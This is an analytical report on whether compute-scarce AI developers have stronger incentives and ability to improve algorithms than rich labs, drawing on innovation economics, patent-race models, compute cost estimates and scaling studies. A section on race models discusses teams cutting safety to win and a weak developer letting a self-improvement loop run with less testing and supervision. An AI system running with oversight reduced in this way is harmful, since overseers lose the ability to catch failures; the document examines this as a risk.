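If a model's value is proportional to effective compute, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the value of each chip. A developer with fewer chips therefore gains less from better algorithms and has a weaker incentive to improve them, as with monetary value in the worked example.

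If value instead rises with the logarithm of effective compute, scarcity makes no difference, because doubling efficiency is worth the same amount to everyone. Charts of AI capability usually have this shape, so the two developers would value the doubling equally if each step in capability were worth the same to both. But a step at the frontier probably earns more, since fewer competitors can offer it.

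In the third case, a developer has a fixed target and needs only a certain amount of effective compute. It can reach that target with chips or with algorithms, so if it already has enough chips, it has no use for better algorithms. Hicks's reasoning works here, and people who make the scarcity argument seem to have this case in mind when they talk about reaching the frontier. But the frontier moves, so the target is fixed only for a developer that would be satisfied with today's best models.

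Acemoglu also gives a formula for technology that multiplies an input, as algorithmic efficiency multiplies compute. In the simplest version, with compute in the place of labour, scarcity encourages innovation only if

compute spending ÷ other spending < (1 − σ) ÷ σ,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between effective compute and everything else the developer uses. If σ is one or more, the condition never holds. Compute took around 60 per cent of costs at MiniMax and Zhipu in 2025, so the left-hand side is 1.5 for them and σ would have to be below 0.4. In other words, chips and other inputs would have to be poor substitutes, so that a developer whose algorithms improved soon ran short of something else, such as data or engineers, and had less use for extra chips.

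The theory fits some low-resource actors much better than others. Hicks was writing about relative prices, and a start-up in California pays roughly the same market price for chips as its larger rivals. It has less money for everything, including researchers, so it has no special reason to save compute. Export controls do raise the relative price of compute for Chinese developers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which proposes a market in compute permits, treats DeepSeek as an example of how a compute shortage can lead to efficient methods. That is plausible, but the paper is arguing for a policy that would deliberately restrict compute, and DeepSeek's success doesn't show how much its American rivals improved their algorithms over the same years.

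Acemoglu shows that when each firm chooses and pays for its own technology, scarcity may change which technology it chooses but won't lead to one that would also have raised net output where the input was plentiful, because firms there would already have adopted it. A Chinese lab might, for instance, have engineers spend months rewriting software to get more out of poor chips, which would be a waste of time for a lab that could buy better ones. Scarcity can lead to real advances if firms learn from one another, because no firm then gets the full benefit of its own discoveries, so they all do too little research to begin with.

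Incentives differ for inventors who sell to others. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes a price effect, which draws them towards saving scarce inputs, and a market size effect, which draws them towards the most abundant input. A company that sells training software wants customers with a lot of chips, so the market size effect could easily be the stronger one.

### What the leader has to lose

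People who expect outsiders to innovate more than established firms usually cite Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model. Suppose a monopolist earns $8 billion a year and could earn $12 billion with a new method. The monopolist would gain only $4 billion a year by inventing it, because the new profit would replace the old one. An outsider who invented the method and took over the market would gain the full $12 billion. Economists call this the replacement effect.

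Gilbert lists Arrow's assumptions: the invention lowers the cost of making an existing product, the inventor gets a perfect and permanent patent, and nobody can compete with the monopolist until the invention arrives. Frontier AI is quite different, because several labs compete closely and their methods leak. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so it had little profit to protect, and the replacement effect is probably weak for such a company. The effect may be stronger for Google, because a better AI product could put its large search profits at risk.

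The outsider in Arrow's model also needs no scarce equipment to serve the whole market. A small AI developer with a better method would have few chips to run it on, and would gain only $100 million from the doubling in the worked example. It could gain more by selling the method, like the entrants Gans and Stern (2000) studied, which license an invention to the established firm or let that firm buy them. A rich lab should be willing to pay up to $10 billion for sole use of a method that doubles its efficiency, so the prospect of a sale could make the small developer's incentive almost as large as the rich lab's.

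In practice the price would be lower. A buyer who has seen how an algorithm works may not need to pay for it, and a patent often gives the seller little protection. Gans and Stern add that the established firm bargains better if it can threaten to develop an imitation, which gives it a reason to keep a strong research team even when it expects to buy. Gilbert concludes that without exclusive rights the advantage usually shifts to large firms, because each can at least use its discoveries on its own large output. Empirical studies moderately support the idea that cost-saving methods are worth more to bigger businesses.

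Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist may even outbid an entrant for the patent on a new method. Suppose the monopolist will earn $10 billion if it gets the patent. If the entrant gets it, the two will compete, and the monopolist will earn $3 billion and the entrant $4 billion. The entrant will therefore pay up to $4 billion for the patent, while the monopolist will pay up to $7 billion, the difference between $10 billion and $3 billion, just to keep the entrant out. The monopolist will bid more because two competing firms earn less in total than one monopoly.

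This result assumes that whoever spends the most is certain to win, that the patent is the only way into the market, and that the winner can't sell it. These assumptions fit AI research badly. Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) showed that if firms can sell patents, the more efficient researcher always wins the race and no firm buys patents to keep others out. In Jennifer Reinganum's model, spending more raises the odds of discovery without guaranteeing it. The established firm then invests less than the challenger when the invention is "drastic", meaning that it makes the old technology irrelevant.

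Which developer has the stronger incentive therefore depends partly on whether self-improving AI would be drastic. If each round gives a modest gain, a rich lab has good reason to keep up because it has a lot to protect. If the loop leads to self-sustaining acceleration, it might make all earlier AI obsolete, and the theory would then give the challenger the stronger incentive. But an invention that would be drastic for a rich lab might not be drastic for the challenger. A challenger with a hundredth of the compute needs a method more than a hundred times as efficient as the leader's before it can ignore the leader, and it has to keep the method secret in the meantime.

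In some models of patent races, where a firm wins once it has accumulated enough research, a follower that is far enough behind gives up because the leader can always respond by speeding up. Ulrich Doraszelski found that followers may instead spend more than the leader when discovery is uncertain and past research remains useful, since the leader can rely on what it already knows and do less new research. His result gives the scarcity argument some support, but the followers in his model lack experience and can gain it by doing more research, whereas a developer with little compute usually can't outspend the leader.

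### Gambling from behind

A developer that gets nothing unless it reaches the frontier should prefer a risky project to a safe one with about the same average result. Suppose the poor developer can choose between a safe project that doubles its efficiency and a risky one that has a 1 per cent chance of multiplying it by 100 and otherwise has no effect. Measured at the old efficiency, the safe project raises its effective compute from $100 million to $200 million, and the risky one raises it to an average of $199 million. The developer should choose the risky project because it has a 1 per cent chance of drawing level with the rich lab, whereas the safe project would leave it at a fiftieth of the lab's level.

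The rich lab should choose the safe project because it is already at the frontier, and if the long shot failed, a rival that had chosen the safe doubling would overtake it. On this measure, scarcity can give the stronger incentive, but only to a developer seeking a prize that it can't reach by safe steps. That excludes a firm that earns a steady income from cheap models. The long shot would also have to deliver a larger gain if the rich lab doubled its own efficiency in the meantime.

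Failures also cost large labs more money. If a training run that uses 5 per cent of a year's compute fails, the rich lab loses $500 million and the poor developer loses $5 million. But the loss is the same share of each budget, and the rich lab can spread its risk over more projects. If independent projects each have a 10 per cent chance of success, a lab that runs fifty has a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one will work, while a developer that can afford only one has a 10 per cent chance. A rich lab can therefore fund a lot of speculative research even if it is unwilling to risk the company on it.

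*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of risk in an AI race, concerns a different kind of gamble. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so cutting safety makes a team faster. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another.

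When each of *n* teams knows only its own capability, its best choice of safety level is *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and *e* = 1, this is half the team's capability. A team with capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25 and would cause a disaster three times out of four if it won. A team with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75. The weaker team takes far more risk but still loses, with a score of 0.25 against 0.75. The more capable team always wins in this model.

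The result changes when everyone knows everyone's capability. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. This stops being worthwhile for the runner-up once the leader's safety falls to Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*. The leader therefore takes more risk when its rival is close. On this reasoning, a rich lab would reduce safety to stay ahead of another rich lab, but hardly at all because of a developer with a hundredth of its compute.

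Armstrong and colleagues assume that there is one prize and that skimping on safety always increases speed. They don't model a bet on an uncertain line of research, so their result supports the scarcity argument only by analogy. It does suggest how a weak team might pursue self-improvement, for example by letting a loop run with less testing and supervision. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes later work by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms share a risk of disaster and keep racing forever if that risk is low, but not if it is high.

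People seem to take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a race game chose between safe and unsafe development, and those in the lead were less likely to choose the unsafe option. The risk they accepted in a separate test did not predict their choices, so the effect seems to come more from a player's position in the race than from a taste for danger. The researchers preregistered two predictions, about risk preferences and about the level of risk in the game, and neither came true. The players were also never short of compute. Those who fell behind could still win, which put them in a better position than a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget.

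## Can better algorithms be found with little compute?

A developer that can't pay for a frontier training run may still be able to pay for the research behind one. The scarcity argument's third premise is that better methods come from experiments small enough for a low-resource developer to run. Published papers support this premise well for methods from the 2010s and less well for recent ones, and they omit most of the cost of research.

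### What published methods cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. All were used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers described their training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total compute for all the models its researchers trained. Barnett's estimate for the transformer is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including the variants its inventors trained to see which parts mattered. They trained all of these models on one machine with eight chips.

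Barnett also recorded how many operations per second each team's hardware could perform, because some innovations need many chips but little total computation. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a full model to check that the result was as good. But several are methods for spreading training over a large cluster, and the team behind one of them used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

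About half of the 36 innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, which a university department can buy. Seven came from academic groups. One of those seven is FlashAttention, which calculates attention while spending less time moving data around the chip. Nearly every large developer now uses it or something similar.

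This much compute costs little. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at a quarter of its peak speed, repeating the transformer experiments would cost about $90. Both assumptions are within the ranges that Denain and Wu (2026) use in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Together, all the experiments in the catalogue used roughly 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $3.3 million, or about 2 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million R&D compute bill for the year to September 2025.

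However, most of the innovations that took little compute are old. Excluding those that took negligible compute, Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the hardware used grew 2.14-fold. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the dollar cost of an innovation roughly doubled annually. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, over a thousand times as much as the transformer. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. At the prices above, that would cost a little over $2 million, which MiniMax could easily afford but most university groups could not.

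Some of this growth may reflect how much hardware researchers had rather than how much they needed. Teams with more hardware used more operations, and a team with a large cluster has little reason to use less compute. Barnett expects that if compute were scarce, researchers would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for different kinds of innovation.

The more serious problem is that papers report successes. Barnett's totals omit failed ideas, early trials, later tests of an innovation on larger models, and everything closed labs keep secret. They also omit post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to reason and follow instructions and now takes a growing share of compute. Barnett therefore calls the totals a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though not on the compute they needed. If one idea in twenty works and each costs $2 million to try, a success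 costs $40 million on average, more than a quarter of that MiniMax bill.

### Finding a method and confirming that it scales

Henry Josephson, who manages research at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, was much less hopeful about small developers. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he argued that the most valuable advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The underlying study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until the model is large. The team estimated compute-equivalent gains from earlier papers, where a gain below 1 means that the method made training less efficient. They then tested some of the methods on models with about 50 million and 110 million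 parameters.

| Method | What it does | Gain estimated from papers | Measured, 50m | Measured, 110m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Relates all words to one another in parallel | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the model for each word | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Relates each word to only some earlier ones | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model runs | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
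| Rotary position embedding | Encodes the order of words | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the model's internal numbers in a steady range | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first four methods are compute-dependent. A small lab that tried sparse attention on the 50-million-parameter model would have found that it nearly doubled the cost of training, and would probably have dropped it. Josephson thinks compute-dependent methods may account for about 99 per cent of the cumulative gain so far. He cites DeepSeek, which did very well with V3 despite being short of chips, but points out that V3's most effective methods were also compute-dependent.

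The experiments are weak evidence for so strong a claim. The two models differ only about twofold in size, and no compute-dependent method beat the baseline on either. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods also falls by about half from one model to the other, from 3.5 to 1.8. Multi-query attention is a poor test case because its main benefit is saving memory when the model runs. The training experiments didn't measure that saving, and an engineer could have calculated it in advance.

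Critics also replied that a method that helps most at large scale can still be found at small scale. The transformer's inventors needed only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and mixture of experts was already useful in fairly small models before anyone applied it to large ones. Sanderson and colleagues concede that compute-dependent innovations "may often be first identified during smaller-scale experiments". A more recent example is Muon, an optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training). It came out of a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible on eight H100s, and the Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it in models thousands of times larger.

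The critics are right about discovery, but developers still have to decide which small-scale successes deserve a large training run. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. Other ideas fail in small models but succeed in large ones. For instance, training GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time. A developer that can run only small experiments will pursue some methods that fail at scale and reject others that would work, unless it can predict how a method scales.

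Such prediction has improved. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Other researchers had found these laws unreliable in small models, which Lourie and colleagues attribute to poor tuning of training settings, such as how far the parameters move at each step. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. A law appeared clearly at 64 combinations and became accurate at 256. The smallest models each train in under an hour on one GPU, so that GPU could train 256 of them in less than eleven days.

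Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer in them. Fewer than 8 per cent of the combinations came close to the best result in the smallest model, compared with 28 per cent in a model with 134 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues then applied their method to where normalisation layers should go in the transformer, a question the field took years to settle, and correctly found that the now standard arrangement does better as models grow.

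This method can help a university group with one or two GPUs study model design, but it is less useful for reaching the frontier. A model with 268 million parameters is tiny next to Meituan's, which has 1.6 trillion, and small errors in the fitted law grow as researchers extrapolate further. The method also holds the training data fixed, but better data may account for most of developers' efficiency gains.

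Longer extrapolations have sometimes worked. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a team that predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of its compute. A thousandth of a $500 million frontier run is $500,000, which a firm like MiniMax can afford many times a year. But the same paper warns that small runs alone can't show whether their findings will carry over. In one case, conclusions about which training data to choose no longer held when other training settings changed. The developer has to check the findings with larger runs, which are the part of the research that a low-resource actor can least afford.

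### Where research compute goes

Labs' budgets suggest that experiments cost far more than published papers imply. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. It based this on press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute whose cost was spread over several years, which Epoch AI assumed to be two. The final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost only about a tenth of the $5 billion. Denain and Wu made similar estimates for MiniMax and Zhipu from documents the two firms published before going public.

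| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute spending in the period studied | $5bn | $141m | $216m |
| Share spent on final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Everything else | $4.5bn | $109m | $189m |

"Everything else" includes experiments, models that were never released and the generation of artificial training data, so it is somewhat larger than experimental compute alone. The figures are in dollars, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments make up a smaller share of operations than of spending. MiniMax's higher share for final runs depends heavily on one video model with very uncertain costs. Without it, the share falls to about 12 per cent.

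OpenAI could have put much of that $4.5 billion into a larger final run, so it presumably thought the experiments were worth more. Good methods might still come from a smaller budget, because a lab with plenty of chips will also try ideas that are unlikely to work when it can do so without giving up anything it badly needs. But MiniMax and Zhipu have no chips to spare, and they too spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs. This suggests that developers need many experiments whatever their budget.

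The catalogue's $3.3 million is less than a thousandth of what OpenAI spent in one year outside final runs. Failures, tests on larger models, secret methods and data generation probably all contribute to the difference, in unknown proportions. A follower can avoid part of the cost by learning what has worked elsewhere. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs, which seems true of MiniMax but not of Zhipu. A developer that hopes to overtake the leaders with its own methods can't save money by learning what has worked elsewhere.

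### How far labour can replace compute

A small developer might make up for missing experiments with better thinking. Researchers can choose experiments more carefully, stop them sooner and get more out of each result. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

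*F* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *F* is effective research effort, *K* is research compute, *L* is labour, γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ), the Cobb–Douglas form. Doubling both *K* and *L* doubles *F* for any value of σ.

Suppose the rich lab has one unit of each input, which gives it an output of 1. A poorer developer has the same labour and a tenth of the compute.

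| | Poorer developer's output | Labour it needs to match the rich lab |
|---|---|---|
| No substitution (σ = 0) | 0.1 | No amount is enough |
| Cobb–Douglas, γ = 2/3 | 0.22 | 100 times as much |
| Perfect substitution, γ = 1/2 | 0.55 | 1.9 times as much |

In the Cobb–Douglas case, γ is the share of its research budget that a cost-minimising lab spends on compute. Two-thirds is plausible, since compute made up around 60 per cent of all costs at MiniMax and Zhipu in 2025. With equal weights, the output would be 0.32, so the choice of weights accounts for some of the difference between the last two rows.

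All three cases favour the poorer developer because it has as much labour as the rich lab. In a closed loop, AI does the research, so labour also depends on chips. If a developer with a tenth of the chips has a tenth of both the labour and the compute, its output is a tenth of the rich lab's, whatever the elasticity.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. They assumed that each lab picks the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do. Under that assumption, σ can be inferred from how strongly the mix responds when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages.

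They got opposite answers from two measures of research compute. When they counted raw operations, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. With equal weights, the poorer developer in the example would produce 0.46 and could catch up with about two and a half times the labour. When they instead counted how many experiments a lab could run at nearly the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that no amount of labour can replace a missing experiment.

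The answers differ because the prices of the two measures of compute moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Raw compute became much cheaper, and labs bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect if it was replacing labour. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because the largest models kept growing. Labs still spent a rising share of their money on them, as one would expect if labour couldn't replace them.

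Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either answer. They note that if the raw-compute version were right, adding the size of the largest models to it shouldn't have changed the estimate, which is some reason to prefer the less hopeful result. But the data on research compute are very weak. They assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, whereas Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply that research compute cost about nine times as much as the final training runs. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't affect the estimates. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong, because it in effect treats the number of such experiments as constant.

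Even that version is partly favorable to small developers. It divides a firm's research compute by the compute it uses to train its own models. A developer with a tenth of a rich lab's compute for each can run as many experiments near the size of its own largest model as the lab can run near the size of its largest, and would improve its methods for models of that size just as fast. It would fall behind only in finding methods for models ten times larger. That limitation matters much less to a firm that sells cheap models than to one that wants to reach the frontier.

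The elasticity also affects whether a closed loop could accelerate without extra chips. In the model, algorithmic quality *A* improves at a rate proportional to *A*^φ × *F*^λ, where φ measures how past progress affects the search for new ideas and λ allows for the waste when many researchers work at once. Progress explodes when φ + λ exceeds 1 if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, φ alone has to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a high φ fairly implausible, since progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

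### Reasons to doubt a hard limit

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, uses the same formula to calculate how much unlimited AI labour could speed up research without new chips. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, close to an estimate for American manufacturing, progress could be at most about six times as fast as today. The limit rises to 32 times with ρ at −0.2 and 1,024 times with ρ at −0.1, and with ρ at zero there is no limit.

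Davidson thinks the lower ceilings are implausible and that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Estimates from manufacturing are based on short periods in which the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two. Studies of longer periods find easier substitution, probably because firms reorganise production around whatever they have most of. Manufacturing data also don't cover workers becoming much cleverer or thinking much faster, which should matter more in research than on a production line.

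The note also points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A lab that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Sceptics answer that experiments near the size of the largest models still need as much compute, since those models grow too. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen for a decade, but algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

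This reply overlooks that a leading lab could have kept up its own supply of such experiments by spending more, even while the worldwide total fell. If a lab's budget grows from $1 million to $100 million per model, it can still spend half of that on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the final run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises a related difficulty, that all existing estimates of the returns to research come from years when compute grew rapidly. Some of the progress that economists credit to research effort may have depended on that growth.

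Josephson accepts that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments but thinks the argument overlooks how large a "small" experiment now is at leading labs. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small compared with a frontier run but very large for an independent researcher. Forethought has similarly argued that when a method works better at scale, its advantage is easier to see in experiments that use more compute.

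Davidson puts the chance of a hundred-thousand-fold rise in effective compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent. Epoch AI finds the case for a compute bottleneck suggestive but poorly supported, and puts the chance of an acceleration that large at about 15 per cent if AI takes over AI research. Both forecasts are about whether a lab could speed up with the chips it already has. A lab with a tenth of the chips could speed up too and remain just as far behind, because the ceilings in Davidson's formula are proportional to compute. If unlimited labour raised the larger lab to 32 times its current speed, the same labour would raise the smaller lab to only 3.2 times the larger lab's current speed.

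*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests more directly whether AI labour can save experimental compute. It gave AI models eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI wrote and ran the code on a single H100, limited to 40 hours of chip time. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's score with 2.3 times less compute, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt. For the leading models, this compute multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

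This substitutes labour for compute, and any developer can buy it. A small developer that switched from human experts to Opus 5.5 would in effect have 2.3 times as many chip-hours for its experiments. But the estimate is rough (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the final scores, as opposed to the speed of reaching the expert's level, have not improved any faster than before. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that give quick feedback and on which an expert can do well with one chip, so the results don't show how much compute good judgement can save when a method has to work in a very large model. A rich lab can also use Opus 5.5, or something better that it hasn't released, and multiply a much larger stock of compute.

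### Experiments that could settle the matter

Nobody has yet measured how much a shortage of compute slows research while holding everything else constant. Epoch AI suggests studying what happens to progress when researchers run short of compute. The cleanest experiment would randomly assign similar researchers to groups that work on the same problem with, say, 10, 100 or 1,000 chip-hours. If the group with the smallest budget made nearly as much progress as the others, σ would have to be fairly high. The experiment could use the *TasteVal* tasks with different limits on chip time, and using AI systems as the researchers would make it affordable to repeat many times.

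A second kind of experiment would test all the innovations that looked promising in small models, including the unsuccessful ones, at several larger sizes. This would show how often small-scale results fail to hold in larger models, which published papers can't show because they mostly report what worked. Barnett proposes a cheaper substitute, asking researchers how much compute they used in total for each experiment they published. The full test is expensive because confirming that a method works at the frontier takes a training run at the frontier. The labs that can pay for one already have their own results from such tests and mostly keep them secret.

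## Do efficiency gains help small developers as much as large ones?

The scarcity argument's second premise is that better methods can replace chips. Once rich labs adopt the same method, the gap in effective compute stays the same if the method helps everyone equally, and widens if it helps more at larger scales. Most estimates of algorithmic progress can't show which has happened, because they assume an improvement is worth the same at every scale.

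### How fast efficiency improves

The usual baseline is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy fell about threefold a year. Newer estimates try to cover more of the development process. Parker Whitfill and two co-authors put the gain for the whole process at 3.5-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale of capability and estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess, which also includes post-training, is tenfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, instead measures the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score.

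| What becomes cheaper | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, to a given accuracy of text prediction | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| The whole process, to a given capability | 3.5 | 2–40 |
| Training, to a given point on a combined benchmark scale | 6 | 2–50 |
| All training, including post-training (best guess) | 10 | 2–50 |
| Running a model, at a given benchmark score | 5–10 | – |

Small developers benefit from the fall in AI running costs, as does anyone else who buys AI. But some of that fall comes from competition and better chips, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes the algorithmic part mostly to distilling large models into small ones, which still requires someone to train the large model.

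The ranges are wide because labs publish so little about their training. One common method tracks how much compute successive models used to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI gives an example of how badly this can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

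The other common method fits a statistical model to compute, capability and release date. Ho's 2024 paper did this, assuming that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill pointed out that this assumption could badly bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The assumption is especially unhelpful here because it rules out any difference in quality between small and large developers' methods.

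Efficiency gains that every developer shares don't help a small one catch up, even when they are fast. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year for everyone, effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year, while that of a developer with a fixed compute budget only triples. To keep pace, the small developer would have to make its own methods fifteen times as efficient each year.

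### What the same ideas were worth at different scales

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, drops the assumption that efficiency gains are the same at every scale. The researchers began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its components one at a time with older ones. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, which is its error in predicting text it had not trained on.

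Most of the gains were small. Moving the normalisation layers made training 1.87 times as efficient, the AdamW optimiser 1.67 times, rotary position embedding 1.44 times and a newer activation function 1.17 times, while the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, including the gain from switching from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, they should have made the modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach's team suggests that an old part does more harm in a new design than it did in the old one.

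The team then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. For each design, they fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

*L* − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α measures how quickly the avoidable part of the loss shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer makes better use of extra compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

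These exponents imply that the switch from LSTMs to transformers widened the gap between large and small developers. Suppose one developer has a hundred times the compute of another and both switch. Each one's effective compute is the LSTM compute that would give the same result. The switch multiplies effective compute by a factor about six times larger for the larger developer (100^(0.093/0.067 − 1)), so the hundredfold gap becomes about 600-fold. The smaller developer is much better off with the transformer, but its avoidable loss goes from 36 per cent higher than the larger one's to 53 per cent higher.

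The other scale-dependent change concerned how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. An influential 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into the model. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study found that model and data should grow equally. Gundlach's team derived a formula for the value of this correction, assuming that developers had really followed the earlier advice. The formula gives almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.2-fold at 10²⁰, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18-fold at 10²⁴. Anyone could read the study and apply it for nothing, but only developers with large training runs had much to gain. (It is unclear how many labs had been using the earlier recipe.)

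Gundlach's team extended its curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the compute used to train a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the methods introduced since 2012 made training 3,360 times as efficient, compared with only about 20 times at 10¹⁶ FLOP. At the larger scale, the move to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, which together account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6, including a factor of two for mixture of experts, an estimate the team took from other papers.

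| | Small trainer | Large trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed with the methods of 2012 | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Compute needed with the methods of 2023 | 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Saving | 20-fold | 3,360-fold |
| Average gain per year | 1.3-fold | 2.1-fold |

Moore's law would improve hardware about 32-fold in ten years, so better chips probably did more for the small trainer than better ideas did.

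The small trainer in this table is an extreme case. An H100 running at a quarter of its peak speed performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in under a minute, and even a student project now uses far more than that. MiniMax and Zhipu are much closer to the frontier, so the sixfold difference in the hundredfold example better reflects their position. A method that everyone could use would still put them at a large disadvantage.

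### Why the measured rate depends on the starting point

Suppose a lab trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, using more compute each year but no new ideas. How fast the models' efficiency appears to grow depends on the baseline. Compared with LSTMs, it appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with compute. It doesn't grow at all when the baseline is an ordinary transformer, because the paper assumes that every model in the series is twice as efficient as that baseline.

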